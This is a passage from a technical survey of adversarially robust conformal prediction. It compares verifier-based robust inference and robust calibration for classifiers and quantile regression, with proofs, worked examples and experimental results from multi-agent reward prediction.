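With two labels, the softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, so exact limits on that difference give exact limits on the score. With three or more labels, the differences may not all reach their limits at the same time. Suppose three labels have logits 0, t and −t, where t can be anything from −1 to 1. Subtracting the first logit from each of the others gives two differences, each with an exact lower limit of −1, so the corner formula caps the first label's probability at 0.576. But the two differences can't both be −1, because one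 rises as the other falls, and the true maximum is 1/3, at t = 0.

To use such dependencies, the verifier has to include the softmax in its calculation. Wei and colleagues derive bounds for this purpose. Let E be the denominator 1 + Σ e^(z_j − z_y), so that the probability is 1/E, and let p_max and p_min be the two corner values of the probability. The curve 1/E is convex, so it lies below the straight line that joins its ends:

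f(x)_y ≤ p_max + p_min − p_max·p_min·E

The right-hand side is a concave function of the logits, so a standard solver can find its maximum efficiently. In the three-label example, E is at least 3 and the bound is 0.463. A second version, which uses the logarithm of E, gives 0.400. Both versions equal p_max at the corner where the probability is highest, so their maximum over the box is never worse than the corner bound.

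CROWN needs linear functions, so it cannot use these curved bounds directly. It can use a tangent plane to one of them, which is also a sound bound. In the example, the tangent plane to the logarithmic version at the centre of the box again gives 0.400.

Other researchers had earlier developed linear bounds for verifying transformers. These bounds approximate each exponential and then the reciprocal by straight lines, and the errors add up. Wei and colleagues compared the bounds on randomly generated boxes of logits and found that, for low-probability labels, the average gap between the older linear upper bound and the true probability was at least ten times the gap for the plain corner bound. This matters for prediction sets because most wrong labels have low probabilities, and whether they are excluded depends on the upper bound. A verifier that handles the softmax step by step should therefore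 also compute the corner bound and use the tighter of the two.

Wei and colleagues made modest gains by applying better softmax bounds to whole networks. They bounded the worst average log loss (minus the logarithm of the true label's probability) of an ensemble of five networks under ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/256. On MNIST (handwritten digits), the bound fell from 0.726 with the older linear bounds to 0.690 with the logarithmic ones. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 3.087 to 2.940 with the best combination, a logarithmic upper bound and a lower bound that works with E itself. Both bounds improved by about 5%. The time per image rose from 10.9 to about 92 seconds on MNIST and from 19.5 to about 95 seconds on CIFAR-10, although they used a general-purpose solver that they had not tuned for these problems.

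Later work has mostly concerned a network's confidence. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) approximates the softmax with a maximum and a piecewise-linear sigmoid. For the top label among n, the error can reach

(n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)²

plus a small term for the sigmoid. The main term is zero for two labels but 0.5 for ten, which is half the range of the score. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, prove that a simpler linear approximation is always more precise. They use it to check that a pruned network agrees with the original wherever confidence is high.

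### A score that needs only one logit

Massena and colleagues avoid the interaction between logits by changing the score:

S(x, y) = 1 − sigmoid((z_y − b)/T)

The sigmoid function is 1/(1 + e^(−a)). The bias b shifts the curve and the temperature T sets how steep it is. The score depends only on the label's own logit, so replacing z_y with U_y gives the best-case score and replacing it with L_y gives the worst-case score. If the bounds on the logit are exact, the bounds on the score are too. Ordinary conformal prediction works with any score, so the coverage guarantee is unaffected, provided b and T are fixed before calibration.

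They compared the two scores on CIFAR-10 with a 90% coverage target and an ℓ2 radius of 0.03. The network was 1-Lipschitz, meaning here that no logit can change by more than the distance the input moves, so every logit stayed within 0.03 of its original value. Robust sets averaged 1.72 labels with the sigmoid score, at 94.9% coverage, and 2.38 labels with the softmax score, at 95.6% coverage.

Without protection against perturbations, the softmax score gave slightly smaller prediction sets than the sigmoid score, averaging 1.088 labels versus 1.144 on a ResNet50, a standard image classifier. The first test used a different network, so comparing the two tests does not show how much of the sigmoid's advantage in the first came from robustness alone.

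Part of that advantage probably comes from the corner formula. It raises the label's own logit by 0.03 and lowers every other logit by 0.03, which multiplies the label's odds, f(x)_y / (1 − f(x)_y), by e^(0.06/T). For the sigmoid score only one logit moves, so the factor is e^(0.03/T). Bounding the differences between logits directly would narrow the gap. For example, if the last layer's weight vectors for two labels have length one and are perpendicular, the difference can change by at most 0.03 × √2, or about 0.042, instead of 0.06.

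The sigmoid score is also sensitive to changes that do not affect the softmax. In the two-neuron network, moving the input from (1, 0.9) to (1.1, 1.0) raises both logits by 0.2. The softmax probabilities stay the same, but both sigmoid scores fall. Which score gives smaller robust sets therefore depends on the network and the method for computing the bounds.

### Scores that depend on ranks

Some popular scores are harder to bound because they depend on the order of the labels. The best known is adaptive prediction sets (APS), which aims to give larger sets to harder inputs. It adds up the probabilities of all labels ranked above y, plus a random fraction of y's own probability. *Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a version without the randomness, which adds up the probabilities from the highest down to and including y's. Regularized adaptive prediction sets (RAPS) adds a penalty for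 labels far down the ranking.

These scores can jump. Suppose three labels have probabilities 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. The first label's score in the simpler version is 0.40, but it becomes 0.79 if a tiny perturbation swaps the top two probabilities. No Lipschitz constant can bound such a change, so Massena and colleagues' method does not cover APS. The corner argument also fails, because the score is not monotone in the label's own logit. As the logit of a second-placed label rises, the label's score rises until the label takes first place, and then the score drops.

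A sound lower bound is still possible if the verifier can settle part of the ranking. Let M be the set of labels that provably rank above y everywhere in the ball, meaning that the lower limit of z_j − z_y is positive. The score always includes the probabilities of y and of every label in M. Their combined share is smallest when their logits are at their lower limits and all the others are at their upper limits:

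best-case APS score = Σ e^(L_j) over y and M / (the same sum + Σ e^(U_j) over all other labels)

For RAPS, the number of labels in M also determines the best rank y can reach, and therefore its smallest penalty. A worst-case score would instead count every label that might rank above y.

How tight the bound is depends on how much of the ranking is proven. In the two-neuron network, the merged difference shows that B always ranks above A, so the best-case APS score of A is exactly 1. With separate interval limits, both logits could be 2.4, so M is empty and the formula gives 0.198. If A ties with or beats B, its probability is at least one half, but using this fact raises the bound only to 0.5. With hundreds of labels, many have nearly equal probabilities, so much of the ranking would remain unproven. Each label also needs its own bound, whereas ordinary APS can build the whole set in one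 pass down the sorted list, as *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) explains.

Neither Jeary and colleagues nor Massena and colleagues test a rank-based score. Randomized smoothing handles such scores more easily because its certificate depends only on the averaged value, as *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* notes.

Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024) come close to a verifier-based version in *COLEP*. Their method corrects a classifier's probabilities with logical rules, such as "a stop sign must be an octagon". It then applies the APS score to each class separately, as a yes-or-no question, so the ranking of the two answers can change only where a probability crosses one half. They bound the networks' probabilities with randomized smoothing, but cite CROWN and interval bound propagation among the existing ways to certify these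 networks.

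## Robust inference and robust calibration

Jeary and colleagues turn bounds on the score into prediction sets in two ways. Robust inference (VRCP-I) runs the verifier on every test input, while robust calibration (VRCP-C) runs it on the calibration data. Each method leaves the other stage unchanged. Both reach the same coverage, but their proofs make different assumptions, which affects where each method can be used.

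### Robust inference

1. Compute the ordinary score S(x_i, y_i) of every calibration example and take the score at rank k as the threshold q.
2. When an input x̃ arrives, run the verifier on the ball of radius ε around x̃ and compute a best-case score S_low(x̃, y) for every label y.
3. Return every label whose best-case score is at most q.

To prove coverage, let (X, Y) be the clean test example and X̃ the input that arrives, which lies within ε of X. Suppose that S(X, Y) ≤ q, meaning that the ordinary set for the clean input would have contained the true label. Then

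S_low(X̃, Y) ≤ min S(x′, Y) over all x′ in B_ε(X̃) ≤ S(X, Y) ≤ q

- The first inequality holds because the verifier is sound.
- The second holds because X is one of the points in the ball around X̃, and a minimum over the ball cannot exceed the value at one of its points. This step uses the limit on the attack and the symmetry of norm balls.
- The third is the supposition.

The returned set therefore contains Y whenever S(X, Y) ≤ q. The clean test example is exchangeable with the calibration examples, so this happens with probability at least 1 − α.

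### Robust calibration

1. For every calibration example, run the verifier on the ball around x_i and compute a worst-case score S_high(x_i, y_i) for the true label.
2. Sort these worst-case scores and take the one at rank k as the threshold q_high.
3. When an input x̃ arrives, compute its ordinary scores and return every label with S(x̃, y) ≤ q_high.

The proof needs two quantities that nobody has to compute. Let S_max(x, y) be the exact highest score of label y over the ball around x, and let q_max be the threshold that calibration with S_max would give. Suppose that S_max(X, Y) ≤ q_max. Then

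S(X̃, Y) ≤ S_max(X, Y) ≤ q_max ≤ q_high

- The first inequality holds because X̃ lies in the ball around X.
- The second is the supposition.
- The third holds because the verifier is sound. Each worst-case score is at least as large as the exact maximum for the same example, and raising numbers in a list cannot lower the one at rank k.

The supposition holds with probability at least 1 − α. S_max is a fixed function of an input and a label, so it is a valid nonconformity score. The calibration examples and the clean test example are exchangeable, so their S_max scores are too, and the usual ranking argument gives the bound.

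This last step fails if the function differs between calibration and test. If an operator calibrates with a radius of 0.05 but has to withstand attacks of radius 0.1, the maximum for the test example is taken over a larger ball than the maxima for the calibration examples, so it tends to rank too high among them.

Jeary and colleagues instead argue the final step by replacing each input with the worst point in its ball and treating the results as independent draws from a new distribution. Treating S_max as a score gives the same conclusion and requires only exchangeability.

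### What the attacker may know

Neither chain of inequalities involves probability. Each one holds for any particular calibration set, test example and perturbation inside the ball. Probability enters only through the supposition, which concerns clean data that the attacker does not control. When the supposition is true, the set contains the right label at every point of the ball at once. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, accordingly put "for all" inside the probability:

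P( Y ∈ C_ε(x̃) for every x̃ in B_ε(X) ) ≥ 1 − α

This guarantee is stronger than a separate one for each fixed perturbation δ. For example, ten perturbations might each remove the true label from the prediction sets of a different tenth of the images. Applying any one of them to all images leaves 90% coverage, but an attacker who chooses the perturbation separately for each image can reduce coverage to zero.

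The attacker may therefore know even the calibration data and the threshold. Submitting a thousand altered versions of the same photograph and keeping the most damaging one doesn't help the attacker either. Methods that rely on random noise usually have to hide something from the attacker. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) use noise to certify single predictions. Their attacker may know the model and the clean input but not the noise drawn for the current query.

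### Loose bounds and the ordinary set

A looser bound lowers S_low or raises q_high. Either change can only add labels to the prediction set, so the coverage guarantee still holds. If a verifier returned the trivial best-case score of 0 for every label, robust inference would return all the labels.

The bounds can come from different verifiers. An operator could use α-CROWN for most calibration images and fall back on interval bounds for those that exceed a time limit. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski explain robust calibration by saying that the bounds on the calibration scores are exchangeable with the bound on the clean test score, which would require computing them all with the same procedure. The proof through S_max avoids this requirement because it applies exchangeability to the exact maxima and requires only that the bounds be sound.

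Jeary and colleagues also prove that, for any input, both robust sets contain the ordinary set. In robust inference, the received input belongs to its own ball, so a label's best-case score is at most its ordinary score. In robust calibration, each example's worst-case score is at least its ordinary score, so q_high is at least q.

The robust inference set also contains the ordinary set of every point in the ball, including the clean input. Robust calibration does not guarantee this. Suppose the thresholds are q = 0.55 and q_high = 0.70, and the true label has a score of 0.54 on the clean input and 0.75 on the received one. The ordinary set for the clean input and the robust inference set for the received input both contain the label, but the robust calibration set doesn't. The guarantee allows for such cases because the true label's worst-case score exceeds q_high with probability at most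 α. Robust methods are commonly explained as covering the perturbed input whenever the ordinary method covers the clean one, which is true only of robust inference.

### The nine-score example

In the running example, the ordinary threshold is 0.55, and at the received input A scores 0.690 and B scores 0.310.

Robust inference keeps this threshold. Linear bounds give A a best-case score of 0.574, so the prediction set is {B}. With interval bounds on the separate logits, that score falls to 0.500 and the set becomes {A, B}. Both sets are valid.

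For robust calibration, suppose the verifier returns worst-case scores of 0.07, 0.14, 0.19, 0.27, 0.36, 0.46, 0.58, 0.70 and 0.90 for the nine calibration examples, in order of their ordinary scores. The eighth smallest is 0.70, so the threshold rises from 0.55 to 0.70. A's ordinary score of 0.690 is just below this threshold, so the prediction set is {A, B}.

### Why neither method always gives the smaller set

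Robust calibration adds the same margin, q_high − q, for every input and label. In the example, this margin is 0.15. Robust inference adds a margin that depends on the input and the label, equal to the amount by which the verifier lowers that label's score, S(x̃, y) − S_low(x̃, y). For label A, this margin is 0.116 with linear bounds and 0.190 with interval bounds. Label A enters the prediction set only if the margin is at least 0.140, so linear bounds exclude it, while interval bounds and robust calibration include it.

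The reverse can also happen. Suppose that at another input a wrong label has an ordinary score of 0.72, but the network is so sensitive there that the label's best-case score is 0.50. Robust inference includes the label because 0.50 is below its threshold of 0.55, while robust calibration excludes it because 0.72 is above its threshold of 0.70.

Robust inference therefore tends to do well when the network is stable around the test input, and robust calibration when it is stable around the calibration examples near the threshold. The experimental results are also mixed. Jeary and colleagues found slightly smaller sets with robust inference on their ℓ2 image tests, but shorter intervals with robust calibration in eight of nine regression settings. With smoothed scores, *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* reports smaller sets when the bounds are applied at calibration time. Massena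 and colleagues note that the two methods coincide when a single constant bounds the change in the score everywhere.

Running both methods and keeping the smaller set for each input does not preserve the coverage guarantee. Each method may miss the true label on a fraction α of the examples, and these may be different examples, so the combined method could miss it on a fraction of up to 2α.

### Asymmetric perturbations

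Robust inference requires the clean input to lie in the region that the verifier searches. For perturbations without the symmetry of norm balls, the search has to cover the inverse ball, which consists of all clean inputs from which the attacker could have produced x̃:

B⁻¹(x̃) = { x : x̃ ∈ B(x) }

As Zargarbashi and colleagues note, if the attacker inserts words into a text, the inverse ball consists of the texts obtained by deleting words. Searching over further insertions would never reach the shorter, clean text, so the second inequality in the proof would fail. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski give a similar example for binary data. If the attacker can switch up to two entries on and five off, the search must allow up to five to be switched on and two off.

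The problem can also arise with ordinary numbers. Suppose an attacker may change a pixel by up to 10% of its value and lowers it from 1 to 0.9. A search within 10% of 0.9 covers 0.81 to 0.99 and misses the clean value. The inverse ball runs from 0.9/1.1 ≈ 0.82 to 0.9/0.9 = 1, so it includes the clean value.

Robust calibration starts from clean inputs and considers what the attacker could turn them into, so it uses the original ball and doesn't need it to be symmetric. The two searches can differ greatly in size. Suppose the attacker may insert one word and the received sentence has ten words. Robust inference has to consider that sentence and at most ten shorter ones, so it can run the model on all of them and take each label's lowest score. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, robust calibration has to bound the score over about 550,000 possible insertions for each ten-word calibration sentence.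 If the attacker deletes words instead, robust calibration has the smaller search.

### A radius that changes after calibration

In robust inference, the threshold q does not depend on ε, so the operator can choose a new radius for each input. Jeary and colleagues recommend the method for cases where the radius changes between inputs. The radius may depend on the received input, and could, for example, be larger for images from an untrusted source. The proof still holds as long as the radius is never smaller than the actual perturbation.

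The threshold in robust calibration depends on the radius, so a new radius requires another run of the verifier on the calibration data. An operator could prepare thresholds for several radii in advance, but switching between them from one input to the next could raise the miss rate. The examples that exceed the threshold at a small radius may differ from those that exceed it at a large radius. An attacker who varies the size of the attack could exploit both groups, so with two radii the miss rate could reach 2α even if the operator always recognised the size correctly. Using the threshold for the largest radius throughout avoids this but produces larger sets.

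### A perturbation larger than assumed

If the perturbation exceeds ε, the region searched in robust inference may not contain the clean input, and a score may exceed S_max in robust calibration. Neither method then guarantees coverage, but coverage does not necessarily collapse, because loose bounds leave some slack and an attack slightly larger than ε may raise the true label's score only slightly.

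Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, study how coverage changes when the attack at test time differs in strength from the one used at calibration. They compute the calibration scores on attacked images instead of certified worst-case scores. For small perturbations, they derive the range of test attack strengths that keeps coverage within β of the target. Its length is

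β / (‖∇f‖ · g)

where ‖∇f‖ measures how steeply the true label's probability changes with the input, and g is the density of those probabilities at the threshold. Coverage is thus most stable when the network changes slowly and few examples lie close to the threshold. Calibrating with a stronger attack moves the range towards stronger test attacks but does not lengthen it. The formula is best read as an approximation, since the bound on the coverage gap behind it can become negative when the calibration attack is strong, which is impossible for the size of a gap.

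Calibrating on attacked images also gives a weaker guarantee than robust calibration, even when the radius is right. If the same attack is used for the calibration and test images, the attacked examples are exchangeable and coverage holds. But a better attack at test time can find higher scores than those in the calibration list. In the proof of robust calibration, this corresponds to a threshold below q_max.

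### Altered calibration data

Both theorems assume clean calibration data. An attacker who can alter them would try to lower the threshold so that fewer prediction sets contain the true label. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* handles an attacker who has altered the inputs of up to m calibration examples. It considers every clean dataset that could have led to the observed one and uses the threshold that gives the largest sets. Finding this threshold requires solving a mixed-integer program.

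If the nine scores in the example came from possibly altered data with m = 1, the worst case is that the eighth example's true score is 0.70 instead of 0.55, so the safe threshold is 0.70. If all nine could be altered, the safe threshold would be the eighth-smallest worst-case score, which is also 0.70. In general, when every calibration input may have been altered within a norm ball, the safe threshold is the same as in robust calibration. The q_high threshold therefore protects against altered calibration inputs or an altered test input, but not against both together.

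To cover both attacks, the operator can combine the two methods by using q_high as the threshold and comparing it with best-case scores at test time. The threshold is at least the clean q, and the true label's best-case score is at most its clean score, so the proof of robust inference still applies. For norm balls, another solution is to run robust calibration with radius 2ε, because the ball of radius 2ε around an altered calibration input contains the whole ball of radius ε around the clean one.

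Changing labels is a different attack because the score of a wrong label can lie far outside the bounds for the right one. In a CIFAR-10 test from *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, changing two calibration labels lowered the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction from 89.7% to 85.9%. A threshold that allowed for two such changes restored coverage to 90.1% but increased the average set size on clean data from 1.41 to 1.62 labels.

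Coverage still holds when the training data are altered, as long as the calibration data are clean, but the prediction sets can become larger or less informative. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) addresses attacks on both training and calibration data by partitioning the data and combining the results by a vote.

### Coverage for one class, one input or one calibration set

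The verifier extends conformal prediction's guarantees from clean inputs to perturbed ones, but it cannot add new guarantees. If ordinary conformal prediction covers a rare class only 60% of the time, robust inference guarantees no more than 60% coverage for that class under attack.

Calibrating each class separately gives coverage for each class. Each class then has its own threshold, and the prediction set includes a label if its score is at most the threshold for that label. Both proofs hold within a class, provided that its calibration and test examples are exchangeable. For 90% coverage, each class needs at least nine calibration examples, and in practice many more, because with only nine the threshold is the largest score. No similar method gives coverage for a single input, because an input has no calibration set of its own.

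The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets, while an operator usually has just one. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) gives a version of adversarially robust conformal prediction that addresses this for controllers, where the change in the score comes from updating a control policy. It requires independent calibration examples and takes the threshold at a higher rank:

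k = ⌈(1 − α + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)) · n⌉

With probability at least 1 − δ, the calibration set then gives coverage of at least 1 − α. (Here δ is a probability, not a perturbation.) The same rank works for VRCP, because the inequalities hold for each calibration set. For the 4,500 calibration images that Jeary and colleagues used, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the rank rises from 4,051 to 4,152. With nine examples, the rank would exceed nine, so no finite threshold would give this guarantee.

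### Choosing between the variants

Robust calibration suits systems that have to answer quickly or run on modest hardware, such as a camera in a vehicle. The verifier runs once per calibration example, before deployment, and bounds only the true label's score. After deployment, a prediction takes no more computation than in ordinary conformal prediction. Robust calibration works best when the radius is known and stable and the model rarely changes, because verification has to be repeated for every new version of the network.

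Robust inference suits systems that make fewer decisions, or more important ones, where a delay of perhaps several seconds per image is acceptable. It can use an existing threshold, and the radius can vary between inputs. But it requires access to the network's weights and enough memory to run the verifier wherever predictions are made.

The operator can reduce that computation without affecting coverage. A label whose ordinary score is at most q belongs in the set, so it needs no verification. For the others, the verifier only has to determine whether the score stays above q throughout the ball, and it can try fast bounds first. In the running example, B enters the set without verification. Interval bounds fail to exclude A, but linear bounds exclude it, so branch and bound is unnecessary.

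## Prediction intervals for regression

For a model that predicts a number, such as a price or an arrival time, the simplest nonconformity score is the absolute error |y − f(x)|, which gives the interval f(x) ± q. This interval has length 2q for every input, so it tends to be too long where the outcome is easy to predict and too short where it is hard.

### Conformalized quantile regression

*Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) lets the interval's length vary with the input. Its model predicts two quantiles of the outcome instead of the average. For 90% coverage, these are usually the 5% and 95% quantiles. The outcome should fall below the first one time in twenty and above the second one time in twenty. A single network with two outputs can predict both.

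To learn a quantile, the network minimizes the pinball loss, which penalizes predictions that are too low and too high at different rates. For the 95% quantile, the loss is 0.95 per unit of error when the outcome is above the prediction and 0.05 when it is below. The loss therefore penalizes predicting too low 19 times as heavily as predicting too high by the same amount, and its average is smallest when 95% of outcomes lie below the prediction. For the 5% quantile, the two penalties swap places.

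The predicted quantiles, low(x) and high(x), already form an interval, but with no guarantee of coverage. Romano and colleagues found that such intervals can cover far too few outcomes when they come straight from a neural network. Their method corrects the interval by calibrating it with the score

S(x, y) = max(low(x) − y, y − high(x))

The score is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the predicted interval, with a minus sign if the outcome is inside the interval. If the quantiles are 2.0 and 5.0, an outcome of 5.4 has a score of 0.4 and an outcome of 4.0 has a score of −1.0.

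The calibration threshold q is the score at the same rank as before. A classifier's operator can then test every label against q, but a number has infinitely many possible values. Fortunately, one can solve the condition for y. The larger of two terms is at most q exactly when both terms are, so y has to satisfy low(x) − y ≤ q and y − high(x) ≤ q. This gives

C(x) = [low(x) − q, high(x) + q]

With q = 0.5, the interval in the example is [1.5, 5.5]. The threshold q is negative when the network's quantiles are too far apart. With q = −0.3, the interval shrinks to [2.3, 4.7].

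On simulated data whose spread varied strongly with the input, Romano and colleagues' method produced intervals with an average length of 1.99, compared with 2.91 for fixed-length intervals. Both methods covered about 91% of outcomes. In *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, Sesia and Candès (2019) later found that Romano and colleagues' method typically gives shorter intervals than another way of calibrating quantiles.

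### The interval under robust inference

For regression, Jeary and colleagues run the verifier on the two quantile outputs. Suppose that over the ball around the received input, low(x′) stays between L_low and U_low, and high(x′) between L_high and U_high. The best-case score of an outcome y is then

S_low(x̃, y) = max(L_low − y, y − U_high)

This is a sound lower bound because neither term can exceed the corresponding term of the actual score anywhere in the ball. Solving for y as before gives

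C_ε(x̃) = [L_low − q, U_high + q]

In the example, suppose the verifier returns the range [1.7, 2.2] for the lower quantile and [4.9, 5.4] for the upper one. The robust interval depends only on the outer limits, 1.7 and 5.4, and equals [1.7 − 0.5, 5.4 + 0.5] = [1.2, 5.9]. The coverage proof for robust inference applies unchanged because it does not depend on how many values y can take.

There may be no input with both a lower quantile of 1.7 and an upper quantile of 5.4. Suppose both quantiles rise together across the ball, from 1.7 and 4.9 at one side to 2.2 and 5.4 at the other. The ordinary intervals at the two sides are then [1.2, 5.4] and [1.7, 5.9], each 4.2 long, whereas the robust interval is 4.7 long.

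If the quantile bounds are exact, the robust interval is the union of the ordinary intervals over the ball. An outcome of 1.3 belongs to the ordinary interval at one side of the ball and 5.8 to the one at the other side, and every value in between belongs to the ordinary interval of some point because the network's outputs change continuously. This assumes that no ordinary interval is empty, and one could be empty only if the threshold were strongly negative. With a classifier, by contrast, combining extremes of the logits that don't occur together could let in a label that no point of the ball would have let in. The proof needs the whole union because the operator doesn't know which point of the ball is the clean input. Any length beyond that union comes from loose bounds on the individual quantiles.

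### The interval under robust calibration

Robust calibration uses the inner limits instead. For a calibration example, the worst-case score is

S_high(x_i, y_i) = max(U_low − y_i, y_i − L_high)

Suppose a calibration example has predicted quantiles of 3.0 and 6.0 and an actual outcome of 6.4, so its ordinary score is 0.4. If the verified ranges for the quantiles are [2.8, 3.3] and [5.7, 6.2], its worst-case score is 6.4 − 5.7 = 0.7. Bounding the quantiles separately doesn't loosen the bound here either, because the maximum of the larger of two terms is the larger of their maximums.

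If the worst-case scores raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, the interval for the received input is

[low(x̃) − q_high, high(x̃) + q_high] = [2.0 − 0.8, 5.0 + 0.8] = [1.2, 5.8]

As in classification, robust calibration adds the same margin for every input, here 0.3 at each end. In robust inference the margin depends on the input, and for this input it is 0.3 at the lower end and 0.4 at the upper end. These differences matter more in regression than in classification because any increase in the margin lengthens an interval, whereas a larger margin changes a set of labels only if it lets in another label.

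Romano and colleagues also describe a version that calibrates the two ends of the interval separately, with an error rate for each. This version extends to robust calibration if one threshold is computed from the values U_low − y_i and the other from y_i − L_high. The two ends can then move by different amounts, which would help if perturbations affected one quantile much more than the other. Jeary and colleagues use a single threshold for both ends.

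### Predicting rewards in multi-agent tasks

Jeary and colleagues tested both methods on three simulated tasks from PettingZoo, a software library for reinforcement learning with several agents. The agents move around a flat world with fixed circular landmarks.

- In Adversary, two good agents try to reach a goal landmark while avoiding one adversary. There are two landmarks.
- In Spread, three agents cooperate to get as close as possible to three landmarks.
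- In Push, one adversary tries to keep one good agent away from the only landmark.

The model receives the initial state of the world and predicts the 5% and 95% quantiles of the total reward over the next five steps. Jeary and colleagues generated 5,000 random starting states and simulated 25 runs of pre-trained agents from each. They used 1,000 data points for training, 2,000 for calibration and 2,000 for testing. The quantile model was a small three-layer ReLU network, and they computed the bounds with CROWN.

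The attacker could change each coordinate of the initial state by up to ε, an ℓ∞ perturbation. The model received the perturbed state but still had to predict the reward of the true state. The target coverage was 90%. The table gives coverage first and interval length second, both averaged over 50 random splits of the data.

| Task | ε | Ordinary | Robust inference | Robust calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
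| Adversary | 0.01 | 0.871 / 0.480 | 0.928 / 0.605 | 0.910 / 0.534 |
| Adversary | 0.02 | 0.834 / 0.484 | 0.951 / 0.673 | 0.923 / 0.606 |
| Adversary | 0.04 | 0.745 / 0.490 | 0.985 / 0.855 | 0.966 / 0.806 |
| Spread | 0.01 | 0.864 / 0.595 | 0.929 / 0.690 | 0.908 / 0.663 |
| Spread | 0.02 | 0.834 / 0.602 | 0.958 / 0.769 | 0.935 / 0.762 |
| Spread | 0.04 | 0.768 / 0.612 | 0.991 / 0.992 | 0.977 / 1.054 |
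| Push | 0.01 | 0.891 / 0.643 | 0.917 / 0.687 | 0.905 / 0.674 |
| Push | 0.02 | 0.875 / 0.646 | 0.934 / 0.721 | 0.910 / 0.711 |
| Push | 0.04 | 0.841 / 0.652 | 0.961 / 0.800 | 0.924 / 0.795 |

The ordinary intervals fell below 90% coverage in every setting, while both robust methods stayed above it. At the largest radius, robust inference lengthened the average interval by 74% in Adversary but only 23% in Push, where the attack also reduced the ordinary intervals' coverage the least.

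Robust calibration gave shorter intervals than robust inference in every setting except Spread at 0.04, where robust inference's were shorter (0.992 against 1.054). In three of the other eight settings (Spread at 0.02 and Push at 0.02 and 0.04), the 95% confidence intervals for the average lengths overlap, so the two methods were nearly tied on length. Robust inference had higher coverage in every setting.

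The reversal in Spread fits a pattern seen in all three tasks. When the radius doubled from 0.02 to 0.04, the length added by robust calibration grew by a larger factor than the length added by robust inference. In Spread, the added length rose from 0.160 to 0.442 with robust calibration and from 0.167 to 0.380 with robust inference. Robust calibration adds the same amount to both ends of every interval, so an added length of 0.442 means the threshold rose by about 0.22. The added length may grow faster with robust calibration because, at large radii, the most sensitive calibration examples raise the threshold, which lengthens the interval for every test input.

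Jeary and colleagues generated the attacks with the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of the model's error once and moves every input coordinate by ε in the direction that increases the error. This finds the worst point for a linear model, but a ReLU network's slope can change inside the ball, so a single step can miss the worst point. The measured coverage may therefore be higher than the worst-case coverage, especially for the ordinary intervals, which have no guarantee under attack. The robust methods' surplus coverage is also hard to interpret, because the 98.5% in Adversary could reflect loose bounds, a weak attack or both.

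### Robust regression since 2025

No later work appears to have combined verified bounds on a network's outputs with conformal intervals for regression the way VRCP does. Massena and colleagues restrict their method to classification. *Provably Efficient and Robust Conformal Prediction under a Realistic Threat Model* (Carlevaro, Oneto and colleagues, 2025) recalibrates for a known list of attacks instead of using verification, and it also reports tests on classification data. The smoothing method in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* extends to regression, but the main experiments cover classification and image segmentation.

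Other researchers certify regression models without conformal prediction. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) uses randomized smoothing to guarantee that a smoothed model's prediction remains stable. Gradient information made the certificates much tighter on a task with rotated handwritten digits. *TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also uses smoothing, to certify predictions of pedestrians' paths. A stable prediction can still be wrong, so neither certificate gives a probability that the true outcome lies in an interval.

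*ConfGuard* (2026) uses sensor data to predict how long a machine will keep working, and builds ordinary fixed-length intervals around the prediction to check the output of maintenance agents based on language models. An attack on the text that those agents retrieve does not affect the interval, because the forecasting model never uses that text. An attack on the sensor data can change the interval, and the paper acknowledges that coverage is then no longer guaranteed. If the forecasting model were a network small enough to verify, one could compute bounds L and U on its prediction, and the interval [L − q, U + q] would restore the guarantee for perturbations of known size.

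Several papers on control and vision combine conformal prediction with formal verification, but for a different purpose. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) first uses conformal prediction to bound the error of a vision system used for control. It then uses reachability analysis to compute which states the whole system could enter if the error stays within that bound. The bound varies with the system's state because vision errors are larger in some states than in others. On a standard control problem in which a car has to climb a hill, an earlier paper, *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), found that state-dependent bounds gave much smaller sets of reachable states than bounds that vary only with time. These bounds cover errors like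 those in the calibration data, but may not cover errors that an attacker could cause.

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) applies ordinary conformal intervals to a learned model of how a system moves. The interval has to hold over a whole trajectory. Calibrating each of ten steps to 99% coverage would guarantee 90% for all ten together, but the paper obtains tighter bounds from a single weighted score for the trajectory. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, calibrate the boxes that a detector draws around runways in aerial images. They use "robust" to mean statistically reliable and do not claim coverage over a perturbation ball.

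The most closely related work in control is *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025). Its method predicts a pedestrian's path and uses conformal prediction to put a tube around it that a self-driving car must avoid. When the car changes its plan, the pedestrian may react, so the old calibration data no longer apply. The method treats this reaction as a perturbation of the outcome y, not the input x, and adds the largest possible size of the perturbation to the tube's radius.

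The method computes the largest shift from Lipschitz constants for the motion of the car and the pedestrian, so it needs no network verifier. The guarantee holds only if those constants are large enough. For a pedestrian, they have to be assumed, because there are no known weights to compute them from.

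## Why loose bounds enlarge the sets

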